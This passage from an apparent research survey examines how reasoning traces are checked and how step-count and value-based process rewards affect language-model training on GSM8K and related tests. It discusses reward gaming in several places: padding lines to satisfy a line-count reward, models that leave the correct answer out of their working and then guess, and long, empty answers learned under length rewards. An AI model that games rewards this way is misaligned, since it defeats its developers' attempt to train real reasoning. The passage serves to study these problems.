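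Most traces have no annotations, so a program has to find the equations in ordinary text. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, does this for GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. The aim is to remove false positives from answer checking, such as a solution that contains 9 × 5 = 50 but still answers 45. The program finds each pair of numbers joined by an operator and followed by a result, recomputes it, and requires at least 80% of the results to be correct. This threshold allows for some parsing failures, but it also passes solutions with one wrong equation in five. Adding two irrelevant true sums to the table's example of a slip would raise its share of correct equations from 2/3 to 4/5, enough to pass this test, though its wrong answer would still exclude it.

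A solution with no readable equations passes the arithmetic test by default. In the first round of Zhang's experiment, about 22% of the solutions with right answers passed this way. The one-line solution to the rolls problem probably would also, because its brackets don't fit the pattern used to find equations. Parsing can also cause false negatives. In 12 × 8 − 70 = 26, a badly written pattern could pick out only 8 − 70 = 26, and the test would then reject a true line.

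Rounding is another source of false negatives. Zhang's program allows a difference of one millionth, so it would count 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 as false. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, accepts any correct rounding at the precision shown. For 0.92979 to the power 2/3, which is 0.95263 to five places, its program accepts 0.9526 and flags 0.95300. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it parsed in 2,250 reference solutions. This is good evidence that the rule seldom rejects correct arithmetic in tidy solutions, though models often write less tidily. A separate model judges conceptual errors.

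Zhang adds two more tests. One tracks named quantities and flags a value that seems to contradict an earlier one. The other applies simple constraints: counts can't be negative, discrete quantities must be whole, and parts should sum to the whole where the program can detect them. Among first-round solutions with right answers, 84.1% passed the arithmetic test, 87.2% the consistency test and 91.8% the constraint test, but only 66.3% passed all three. The three failure rates add up to 36.9%, only slightly more than the 33.7% of solutions that failed at least one test, so most rejected solutions failed only one.

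Zhang describes the rejected third as lucky guesses with flawed reasoning. A third is a high proportion for grade-school arithmetic, and the consistency rule may partly explain it. The rule flags a quantity if its value changes by more than 50% between mentions more than two steps apart. Suppose a bakery sells 70 of its 96 rolls, and a correct trace has "there are 96 rolls" in its first step and "there are 26 rolls" in its fourth. The rule flags this as an inconsistency because the value has fallen by 73%. Zhang audited 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimates false rejections at between 1.8% and 3.5%, depending on the training condition. An independent audit would be useful.

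Constraints can catch some errors that carry into later lines. If the slip were 12 × 8 = 87, the later lines would give 17 rolls and 8.5 bags, which would fail a check that the number of bags is whole. The wrong plan's 83 bags would pass that check. Its 166 remaining rolls are more than the 96 baked, but a program can detect this only by interpreting the question to work out that the remaining rolls are part of those baked.

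### Equations with an unknown

Algebra is harder to check because many lines are true only for certain values of the unknown. In another problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. One solution correctly reaches 5*x* = 100 and then gives *x* = 25, with the annotation 25=25. The annotation is true, but the error is in the step from 5*x* = 100 to *x* = 25, which the calculator doesn't test.

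The equation 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 has the solution *x* = 17. A trace that multiplies only the first term in the bracket would write 3*x* − 4 = 2*x* + 5 and conclude that *x* = 9. Counting the lines would not catch this error, because a correct solution has about as many. Checking where the numbers come from would also miss it, since 3, 4, 2 and 5 are all in the question.

Several value checks would find the slip. If the trace writes the expansion separately, as 3(*x* − 4) = 3*x* − 4, a program can test it at sample values. At *x* = 1 the left side is −9 and the right side is −1. The correct expansion, 3*x* − 12, equals the left side for every *x*. A program can also solve each line and compare the solutions, which here change from 17 to 9. It can also substitute the trace's answer, 9, into the original equation, which gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right. This substitution needs no reference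 answer, but it can't be done until the trace has an answer, and it doesn't locate the mistake. If the correct answer is available, substituting 17 into each line does locate the mistake, because the first line gives 39 on both sides and the second gives 47 on the left and 39 on the right.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) tests equations at sample values while a model is still writing. A program extracts each finished equation, splits chains such as *a* = *b* = *c* into pairs, and compares the two sides numerically with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A check can pass, fail because the two sides don't match, be unable to evaluate the equation, or time out. Only a failed check interrupts the model.

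The program has to distinguish identities, which hold for every *x*, from equations that set a condition on *x*. It skips equations with a lone symbol on one side, which it treats as definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. This filter removes *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which has an *x* only on the left. But because 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 has an *x* on both sides, the published rules, applied literally, would treat it as an identity, test it at some value other than its solution, 17, and reject the question's own equation. The filter would also skip the trace's wrong conclusion, *x* = 9, as a definition.

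Algebra also allows many correct ways to write the same expression, and a program that compares only their form can treat (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 as different. Testing both at sample values avoids this problem. *T1* (2025), a study of small models that check solutions by writing code, gives an example in which a generated program rejected a correct solution for this reason, while the model verifier accepted it. In another example, a generated program caught the error 37 × 2 = 374, which the model verifier had accepted.

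Sometimes every line follows from the one before and the answer is still wrong. To solve √(*x* + 6) = *x*, a trace squares both sides to get *x* + 6 = *x*², rearranges to *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0, factors this as (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0, and gives the solutions 3 and −2. Substituting 3 into the original equation gives 3 on both sides, but substituting −2 gives √4 = 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so only 3 is a solution.

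Squaring is a valid step, since any number that solves the first line also solves the second, but it introduces the extra solution −2. A check that tests only whether each line follows from the last would pass the whole trace, and so would one that substitutes the correct answer, 3, into each line. A check that requires every line to have the same solutions would flag the squaring step, but it would also flag that step in a correct trace that later discards −2. The reliable test is to substitute every proposed answer into the original equation at the end. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) classes failure to eliminate such extraneous solutions as a constraint error, separate from errors of calculation or reasoning.

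Comparing algebra checks requires wrong traces whose errors are already known. *MalruleLib* (2026) is a possible source. It turns 101 mistaken rules documented in research on mathematics students into programs that produce step-by-step work, with 498 problem templates. Nine language models predicted a student's mistakes 3 to 15 percentage points more accurately when they could read the student's steps as well as the answers. However, the programs reproduce students' errors, and language models may make different ones.

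### A score for an unfinished search

In the number puzzle Countdown, an intermediate result can be correct and relevant but not help the player reach the target. The puzzle comes from a television game that began in France in 1972, according to *The (Final) Countdown* (2015). The player is given some numbers and a target, adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of the numbers, replaces them with the result, and repeats. In the version in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the player must use every number exactly once, while in *LLM-First Search* (2025) each number can be used at most once. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined using four operations, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible first moves. There are then 3 × 4 = 12 possible second moves and 4 possible third moves, for a total of 1,152 paths.

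A failed attempt at Countdown may contain no false equation and no number from outside the puzzle. Recomputation and provenance can confirm that it followed the rules, but to guide a search, a check must estimate whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, wrote two simple estimates by hand. For remaining numbers *n₁*, …, *n_k* and target *T*, the sum heuristic is

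$$h_{\text{sum}}=\Big|\,T-\sum_i n_i\Big|$$

and the multiply heuristic is the distance from the same sum to the nearest factor of the target:

$$h_{\text{multiply}}=\min_j\Big|\,f_j-\sum_i n_i\Big|$$

With the numbers 12, 5, 4 and 3 and a target of 25, the sum heuristic scores a dead end as closer to the target than a step that leads to a solution. The step 12 + 5 = 17 leaves 17, 4 and 3, whose sum is 24, so the distance is 1, but no combination of these numbers makes 25. The step 12 − 5 = 7 leaves 7, 4 and 3, whose sum is 14, so the distance is 11, although two more steps reach the target: 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 − 3 = 25.

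Replacing two numbers with their sum never changes the total, so all six possible additions leave a distance of 1 in this puzzle. Only one of them, 4 + 3 = 7, can lead to a solution, through 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 × 5 = 25, but the sum heuristic gives it the same score as the other five. The multiply heuristic also gives all six a distance of 1, because 25 is a factor of itself. It gives 12 − 5 a distance of 9.

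The harm from a poor score depends on how the search uses it. Gandhi and colleagues used a breadth-first search that keeps only the best one to five branches at each step. On this puzzle, it would discard 12 − 5 at any of those limits because six additions rank higher, and its success would depend on whether it kept 4 + 3. They also used a depth-first search with a threshold equal to the target. If the search discards only states with a distance above 25, it keeps 12 − 5. (The published pseudocode reverses the inequality, which looks like a slip.) A loose threshold makes a poor score less harmful but lengthens the search.

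Gandhi and colleagues ran such searches on 500,000 puzzles with four numbers. Every puzzle had a solution, but only about 57% of the searches found one. A small language model trained on records of these searches solved 51% of puzzles with new sets of numbers and made about two arithmetic errors per search. Recomputing every line would penalise these errors equally, including any on branches the search had abandoned. After further training based on correct solutions, the models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the hand-written searches could solve, so the heuristics in those searches did not firmly limit what the models could learn.

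### Which errors models make

How much recomputation can catch depends on how often models slip and how often they choose the wrong plan. To separate the two, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the reasoning in each response with a wrong answer into a Python program, then ran it so that the arithmetic would be correct. If the program returned the correct answer, they classed the original error as one of arithmetic or copying, and otherwise as logical. On the rolls problem, the program for the slip would return 13, and the program for the wrong plan would still return 83. In a manual review of 200 responses, the method had classified 197 correctly.

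The evaluation covered nine models, with 5,000 variants of GSM8K problems at each of six ranges of numbers. As the numbers grew, arithmetic and copying errors became more common. Logical errors also increased in every model except GPT-4o, even though the problems still required the same reasoning. In Gemma 2 2B, the logical error rate rose by 14 percentage points between the smallest range and the largest. A perfect calculator would therefore prevent only some of the additional errors that large numbers cause.

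Other studies of word problems also find that calculation errors are a minority. In *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024), errors of comprehension and logic made up 64.3% of the total on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and 73.8% on GSM8K. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reports that the most frequent errors were in setting up the problem, for example by misreading a percentage or the word "double". Recomputation would catch some of the rest, such as a response that added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595.

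*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a finer breakdown of 582 errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebraic manipulation | 135 |
| Knowledge of concepts | 32 |

The 135 include 61 wrong calculations and 39 faulty algebraic operations, which are the natural targets for recomputation and make up 17% of all errors. Most of the others are miscounts, such as a wrong number of elements in a set. The 17% share would probably be somewhat higher on text-only problems, because 69 of the errors in understanding came from misreading figures, tables and graphs. A provenance check might catch some of the 31 cases in which a model added a condition that was not in the problem.

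Recomputation catches more errors in symbolic mathematics, where most steps manipulate expressions. Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 such problems and found an equation that failed the check in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. When an equation failed, their program reported to the model that the two sides were unequal and let it continue from there. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. That last model gained the least, and the check flagged its answers least often.

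Answers that contain a failed equation are often correct. The check flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, but only 37.6% of that model's unaided answers were wrong. Even if the check flagged 72% of the wrong answers, those would make up only about 27% of all answers. At least a quarter of all its answers therefore contained a flagged equation and still ended correctly. In some of these, the model may have corrected its own mistake. Others may be false alarms, which Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge can happen when an equation holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, √(4*x*²) = 2*x* is true in a problem that says *x* is positive, but fails if the program tests it at −1, where the left side is 2 and the right side is −2.

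## Does rewarding the number of steps or calculations improve arithmetic?

Training a model on a count of steps or calculations might improve its arithmetic, perhaps by getting it to write out work that it would otherwise skip, even though a count can't be used to distinguish a right solution from a wrong one. In the most direct test, Ahmadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 reward functions for GSM8K and trained a small model with each. The best function counts lines. Adding it to a fixed set of rewards for format and correct answers raised accuracy on the test set from 43.8% to 64.9%.

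That is a large gain from a check that doesn't test whether anything is correct. Part of it may come from the model learning to put its answer where the grader checks for it, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

### The search

Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI, wrote the reward functions, ten in each of five rounds. Its prompt contained 20 random training problems with their final answers, an example of a reward function, and a list of names it could not reuse. A validation program rejected code that imported unapproved modules or failed in a restricted environment. It then called each function on dummy inputs to confirm that it returned a list of numbers of the right length. These checks can't detect a function that runs but rewards the wrong thing.

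Ahmadi and colleagues used each function that passed, alongside three fixed rewards, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps. They loaded the model in 4-bit precision and trained only about 83 million added parameters, so one run took 40 to 50 minutes on a single graphics card and the whole search took about 40 hours. They tested every trained model on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Before each new round, they gave Kimi K2 the names and test scores of the earlier functions and asked it to cover aspects of mathematical reasoning that those functions had not covered.

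Two of the three fixed rewards are for format. The model has to put its working between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A trace earns 3 points if both pairs are in order, plus half a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and loses a point for each tag that is missing or duplicated. The third reward gives 3 points for the exact answer, 0.9 for an answer within 10%, 0.5 for one within 20%, −1.5 for anything further off and −2.5 if the program can't find a number. The format rewards range over 9 points in total and the answer reward over 5.5, so formatting can change a trace's score more than the answer can.

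Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the functions by F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Let *TP* be the number of questions the model answers correctly, *FP* the number with a readable but wrong answer, and *FN* the number with no readable answer. Then F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). Every question falls into one of these groups, so accuracy is *a* = *TP*/(*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), and dividing the top and bottom of F1 by the number of questions gives

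$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

Under these definitions, F1 depends only on accuracy and ranks the functions in the same order. It treats an unreadable answer like a wrong one, so it does not balance correct answers against format compliance, which was their reason for choosing it. The formula is still useful for converting the F1 scores in their results back into accuracies.

### What the best functions reward

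| Reward added to the fixed three | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.438 |
| Number of lines in the working | 0.649 |
| Presence of a calculation | 0.647 |
| Numeric content of the working | 0.643 |
| Calculations and a correct answer | 0.638 |
| Completeness of the reasoning, with the answer | 0.605 |

The winning function is the line count from the worked GRPO example. It gives its maximum of 3 points for three or more non-blank lines, and −1 if it finds no working between the tags. Ahmadi and colleagues describe it as counting distinct lines, but the code doesn't remove duplicates, so a model could get all 3 points by writing "Let me think" on three separate lines.

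The second function searches the working for arithmetic, such as digits on either side of an operator. It returns a fixed bonus if it finds any, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the working is missing. It doesn't recompute the calculation.

The fourth function in the table also compares the answer with the reference. A right answer earns 4 points with two or more calculations in the working, 3 with one and 2 with none. A wrong answer earns 0 with two or more calculations and −1 with fewer. On the bakery problem, a trace with three separate equations gets 4 points if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The correct one-line solution (12\*8−70)/2 = 13 gets 3, because the bracket interrupts the pattern and the program finds only 12\*8. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the function still favours attempts with two or more calculations by one point.

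The first four functions differ in accuracy by about one percentage point. When Ahmadi and colleagues repeated one of their later training runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.7 points, so the order of these four could easily be due to chance. One function requires three lines of any content, another requires only a single calculation, and another depends mostly on the answer, yet they worked about equally well. This is some reason to doubt that the counting itself helps. The three whose rules are described above also penalise traces that lack properly tagged working, which has little to do with reasoning, so they are format rewards as well as process rewards.

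Among the ten best functions, the four that score only the process had a mean F1 of 0.759, the four hybrids had 0.757, and the two that score only the outcome had 0.695. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that process scores help more because the fixed rewards already cover correctness, though they call the evidence suggestive. The comparison would be more informative across all 50 functions, because the top ten exclude the process scores that failed, at least one of them badly.

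### Three functions that ruined training

The worst function left the model with 3.0% accuracy. It gives 5 points for a right answer with at most 30 words of working, and smaller bonuses for right answers with longer working. After training, the model gave a readable answer to almost every question but got 1,270 of 1,319 wrong. It had learned to write almost no working and then an arbitrary number. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar fall in accuracy when they trained a model to answer with no working.

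Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three collapses to aggressive penalties with no correctness gate. That explanation doesn't fit the worst reward function, which by their own description gives bonuses only for right answers. More likely, the model was rewarded for short traces on easy problems, where it could be brief and still right, and the habit then spread to problems that need working. Once most attempts were brief and wrong, too few right answers remained for any reward to reverse the habit.

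The second function gives −1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the working and +1 if it doesn't. It was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, but a normal solution computes the answer in its last step. In the bakery problem, a trace that writes 26 ÷ 2 = 13 scores −1. The description suggests that the function searches for the answer as a string of characters. If so, it would also penalize a trace for the cookie problem, where the answer is 6, for containing 96 or 16. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%.

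The collapse probably begins with problems that the model always gets right. All four attempts at such a problem earn the same answer score, so GRPO reinforces whichever one leaves the answer out of its working. The point values alone don't explain the collapse here either. When the tags are in order, a right trace that contains its answer still scores higher (3 − 1 = 2) than a wrong trace that avoids it (−1.5 + 1 = −0.5).

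The third function gives 3 points if the working is between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 otherwise. Here the bonus can directly outweigh correctness. A right answer with 450 characters of working gets 3 − 1 = 2 points from the answer and length rewards, while an answer that is 10% off gets 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 if its working is within the length limits. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, which Ahmadi and colleagues attribute to the sudden drop in reward above 400 characters cutting short the working on harder problems. That seems right for long problems, but it is less clear why accuracy fell so far on a test that also contains many short ones.

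They recommend keeping the three fixed rewards on at all times, as a steady correctness signal to prevent this kind of collapse, but those rewards were on during all three of these runs.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

After the search, Ahmadi and colleagues combined several of the best functions into ensembles by adding their scores. They also measured some of the models again with a flexible grader, which looks for a number anywhere in the output if the answer tags are missing or faulty. The table below includes the share of unreadable answers, calculated as *a*(1/*R* − 1) from their figures for accuracy *a* and recall *R* = *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*).

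| Rewards added to the fixed three | Strict accuracy | Unreadable answers | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Line count only | 0.649 | Not reported | 0.669 |
| Three best | 0.585 | 19% | 0.677 |
| Five best | 0.651 | 7% | 0.672 |
| One from each round | 0.660 | 8% | 0.673 |
| Five at random | 0.024 | 1% | Not reported |

These results give no reason to think that combining process checks improves arithmetic, since flexible accuracy is between 66.9% and 67.7% with one, three or five added functions. On the strict measure, five functions clearly beat three, and Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles provide a stronger training signal. But the model trained with three was as good at arithmetic as the others and scored lower because it put its answer in the wrong place more often.

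The same doubt applies to the main result, and the reported figures can't resolve it. For the model trained on the fixed rewards alone, the paper reports a strict accuracy of 43.8% but no flexible accuracy. If a third of that model's outputs contained the right number outside the answer tags, rewarding the line count would have improved only its formatting.

This may be too pessimistic. Ahmadi and colleagues report that recall was above 0.8 for most of the 50 functions. If it was also at least 0.8 with the fixed rewards alone, then at most 11% of that model's answers were unreadable, and the flexible grader could raise its accuracy to no more than 55%. The line-counting model would still be 12 points ahead. Under that assumption, better formatting explains at most about two-fifths of the gain, and something else, perhaps more thorough working, explains the rest. Running the flexible grader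 on the baseline model's saved outputs would take little effort and remove the need for the assumption.

NVIDIA's *Model Information* page lists a GSM8K score of 77.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before this training, from a test that puts eight worked examples in the prompt. Every model in the search scored lower. The tests differ in their prompts, answer extraction and probably numerical precision, so the gap doesn't prove that training did harm. But even after rising from 43.8% to 64.9%, the score was still below what the original model can reach with a different prompt, so the rewards may have helped the model show an ability it already had.

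Ahmadi and colleagues compare their model with five others of similar size, but not with the untrained Llama. The best of the five scored 63.4%, and they conclude that their model leads its size band. However, Phi-4-mini scored 62.9%, while its reasoning version scored 40.9%. It would be odd for a reasoning model to be so much worse at grade-school arithmetic, and a limit on output length is one possible explanation. If test conditions can change a score by 20 points, the ranking is weak evidence of arithmetic ability.

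### Did the search itself help?

The search used the test set to rank the functions, to give Kimi K2 feedback and to report the final result. Researchers usually set aside some of the training problems for the first two purposes. Kimi K2 could not learn anything about individual test problems from the scores it saw, so it was unlikely to tailor functions to them. Picking the highest of 50 noisy scores is the greater risk. If all 50 functions were equally good and their accuracies varied only by chance, with the standard deviation of 1.7 points from the repeated runs, the best would still beat the average by about 4 points. That would noticeably inflate the winner's score, but by far too little to explain a gain of 21 points.

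The baseline also comes from a single training run, which could have been unlucky. However, most of the 50 functions gave F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65, around the baseline's 0.609, and so many separate runs would be unlikely to land near an unrepresentative result. This clustering also suggests that most of the functions made little difference. Only six brought accuracy above 60%.

Ahmadi and colleagues claim that the gain comes from the loop of ranking and feedback, not just from having more rewards. Their main evidence is that the ensemble of five randomly chosen functions reached only 2.4%. But that draw included the bonus for short working, which had already ruined training when added alone. A random draw of five from this pool has about a 72% chance of containing none of the three functions that caused collapses, so a second draw might well have given an ordinary result. The collapse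 does show that one bad function can overwhelm seven others.

A random ensemble can test only whether choosing the top-ranked functions from the pool helps. Even a better draw with a good score would not have shown whether telling Kimi K2 the earlier scores helped it write better functions, because all 50 functions came from the same loop. Testing that would require another 50 functions written without those scores.

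The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, with a dip in the third. Each average covers only ten functions, and replacing a typical function with one that collapses training lowers it by about 0.05, more than the whole rise. The median also rose between the first round and the last, and this is better evidence of some improvement because a single collapse hardly affects it. However, the data cover only five rounds of a single search.

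### Did the model pad its working?

Ahmadi and colleagues examined the traces of a model they had trained with a reward for writing three lines, to see whether it was padding its working. The model wrote 6.13 lines per problem on average, about twice what the reward requires. Correct traces averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in correct traces and 51% in incorrect ones. The researchers argue that if the model had been padding with empty lines, correct and incorrect traces would look alike or the incorrect ones would be longer.

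Multiplying out the numbers gives roughly 4.1 lines with arithmetic in a correct trace and 2.8 in an incorrect one, plus about 2.5 other lines in each. The additional lines in correct traces are therefore mostly calculations, which is mildly reassuring.

The audit is a weak test for gaming, though. The reward function discards blank lines, so padding with them could not have raised the reward. A line of filler text could, but only up to the third line. About nine in ten traces had at least three lines, so by the end of training the count probably gave most attempts the same 3 points and no longer affected what the model learned. Even a model that was exploiting the function would gain nothing by writing six lines of filler instead of three.

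The difference in line count between correct and incorrect traces is also only a correlation. A model that finds every step of a problem writes more lines and is more likely to be right, whatever the reward. The incorrect group seems to include outputs whose answer the grader couldn't read, because the overall average is consistent with the two group averages only if those outputs are counted as incorrect. Some of them may have missing or unfinished working, which would lower the group's line count.

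A more useful audit would compare the traces with those of the baseline model. If rewarding line count had taught the model to write two more correct calculations per problem, that would be direct evidence that the reward works as intended. If the two extra lines only restated the question, the gain in accuracy would need another explanation. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't rule out subtler gaming. They also note that 500 training steps are too few to reveal effects that appear only in longer training, and suggest retraining with the best functions for 2,000.

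### Other uses of step counts

Step counts are fairly common in open training code. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* recommends a ready-made function, "reasoning_steps_reward", for encouraging step-by-step reasoning. Swift's *Reward Function* page, however, describes five built-in rules, including accuracy, format and repetition, and none of them counts steps.

In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for decisions about hospital patients, the step reward is min(1, *k*/3), where *k* is the number of step markers in the reasoning. Numbered lists, bullet points and transition words count as markers. The developers used this reward to stabilise early training of their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but not for their models with 7 and 8 billion, which suggests they saw it as temporary support for a weak model. They turned on a repetition reward for the smallest model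 at the same time, so this isn't evidence that the step reward works.

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, used the same formula on arithmetic. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems and repeated each setup five times. The table gives each reward's weight and the average accuracy on the test set.

| Reward | Simple | With length | With length and steps |
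|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lack of repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step markers | – | – | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |

The simple setup did best by a wide margin, which Pradipta takes as support for a "less is more" principle. The separate effect of rewarding step count is unknown, because no setup adds that reward to the simple one. Of the two complicated setups, the one with the step reward scored 7 points higher, but three of the five runs without the step reward collapsed, so the difference may only reflect which runs happened to fail.

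The length reward is a more likely cause. It scores both right and wrong answers higher the longer they are, up to 500 tokens. A wrong answer of almost no length scores −0.9 and one of 500 tokens scores −0.1. After weighting, that difference is only 0.08, but because GRPO rescales the scores in each group, it can still determine the whole update when every attempt is wrong. Pradipta found that the models learned to write long answers with little content. Such length rewards are standard in open-source code. For example, maxent-grpo's *maxent grpo.rewards.basic* module provides one compatible with Open R1, Hugging Face's open project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

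In the thesis, models from the setup that didn't reward steps still used markers such as "First" and "Step 1" in 64.9% of their answers. When writing out steps helps a model reach the right answer, an outcome reward already encourages it, so also rewarding the number of steps may add little.

With the step reward, nearly all answers contained markers, but accuracy was far lower. Pradipta also reports that answers with markers were right about 48% to 52% of the time in every setup. That is inconsistent with an overall accuracy of 29.9% in a setup where nearly every answer has markers, unless the averages cover different runs, so the detailed figures on markers need checking before anyone relies on them.

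Some developers reward fewer steps instead. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes Step Pruner, a method for shortening the traces of models that write too much. It penalises redundant steps and gives no step reward when the answer is wrong. This resembles the bonus for short working that ruined training in the GSM8K search, since both favour brevity only in right answers. A likely difference is how much each model can cut before it loses working that it needs. A model that checks the same sum three times can drop two of the checks, but a small model that writes six short lines has less it can safely remove.

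During training with Step Pruner, the model first removed redundant steps and later began merging related steps into one paragraph. Merging steps lowers the step count and adding line breaks raises it, but neither changes the amount of reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a method of averaging step scores happened to penalise traces with more steps, and the model eventually wrote its entire solution as a single step.

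## Does checking the intermediate values themselves work better?

A count rewards a trace for having steps, whatever is in them. A value check is stricter, but a developer who wants to train with one first has to know what the intermediate values should be. One way to get them is to run a program that solves the problem and record its variables at set points. For the bakery problem the program needs three lines:

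```
baked = 12 * 8       # 96
left  = baked - 70   # 26
bags  = left / 2     # 13
```

The recorded values are 96, 26 and 13, the same values the reference match took from a worked solution. Comparing a trace with them can therefore catch a wrong plan as well as a slip. A program can also produce values for any number of trays and rolls, so a developer can make thousands of problems from one solution.

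Researchers were already using programs as filters in 2024, discarding solutions whose final answers disagreed with a program's output. Recording the values of the program's variables lets the same program provide process rewards. But someone has to write the program, and the values are reliable only if it correctly solves the same problem given to the model.

### A reward for the share of steps completed

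Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, collected 10,008 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, along with solutions the site had accepted. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, added print statements to each solution at points where an important variable changed or the program chose between branches. Running the program then gave the answer and a record of how the program reached it.

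The same model rewrote each problem as a story with specific numbers, because models tend to recognise competition problems and try to recall code for them. In a preliminary test, a Qwen3 model tried to write code in 38.7% of its attempts at the original problems and in 0.7% of its attempts at the rewritten ones. However, rewriting can introduce errors. If a story has 21 trays but the program received 12, the recorded values are correct for 12 trays rather than 21.

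Their Code-Instrumented Reward is

$$r=\frac{k}{K}$$

where *K* is the number of steps in the reference solution and *k* is the number that the trace completes correctly. During training the model puts an explicit marker between its steps. Suppose it tries the bakery problem four times and fails each time. One trace gets 96 and 26 but slips in the last division, one gets only 96, and two get nothing right. Their rewards are 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. An outcome reward would give all four the same zero.

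The formula has no separate term for the final answer, so a trace that completes nine of ten steps and then answers wrongly still gets 0.9. This reward overvalues near misses, as a checklist that gives partial credit does.

Zhang and colleagues compared rewards on one model, Qwen3-8B, using GRPO each time. The scores are averages over six general reasoning tests, four mathematics tests and three code tests.

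| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Final answer right or wrong | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Share of steps completed | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 61.4 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 62.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

Training with the step reward raised scores over the starting model by 5.0 points on general reasoning and 3.8 on mathematics, compared with 3.6 and 2.7 for the outcome reward. So most of the improvement came from training on these problems with either reward, and checking the steps added 1.4 and 1.1 points. On code, the step reward did slightly worse than the outcome reward.

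Even these differences depend heavily on single tests. In mathematics, three-quarters of the extra 1.1 points come from AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, where the score rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, or two more problems solved. The average on the other three tests rose by only 0.4 points. On general reasoning, most of the advantage comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stronger evidence comes from 4,695 held-out problems made in the same way as the training problems, where the step reward scored 54.5% and the outcome reward 52.2%. With this many problems, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, though another training run could still give a different result.

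The comparison might also understate the value of checking steps, because Zhang and colleagues trained on problems that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. When some attempts succeed and others fail, an outcome reward already separates good traces from bad ones. Step scores should matter most when every attempt fails, but the selection removed problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts.

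According to Zhang and colleagues' appendix, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads each trace beside the recorded values and decides which step the trace has reached. They describe their reward as "perfectly accurate", which is true of the recorded values, but the comparison depends on the model's judgement, and they give no error rate for it. The model can recognise 26 written as "twenty-six" and might accept a different route to the answer. It might also give credit for a step that the trace mentions but never completes.

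The poor results of the two trained reward models are weaker evidence that exact values help than they appear. Both models were trained on mathematics problems but had to score stories about grids, strings and simulated processes. They also had to score each step without the recorded values, which the judge was given. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of having the right values from that of a better scoring method.

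### Predicting what a program does

Exact comparison is easiest when the question is a program. In code execution tasks, the model reads a short Python function and an input and predicts the output without running the code. An interpreter can supply every intermediate value, and nobody has to translate a word problem into code. The model doesn't have to choose a plan, because the program fixes the order of the steps. These tasks therefore test careful calculation more than understanding of word problems, and most errors on GSM8K come from misunderstanding the problem.

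Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turned the interpreter's record into questions with a single correct answer, such as which line runs next or what value and type a variable has after a given line. The reward is

$$R=2\big((1-\alpha)\,O+\alpha\,W\big)$$

where *O* is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the share of questions about the steps that the model answers correctly. They used up to ten questions per program and set α to 0.5, so a model that predicts the output and answers seven questions out of ten gets 1 + 0.7 = 1.7.

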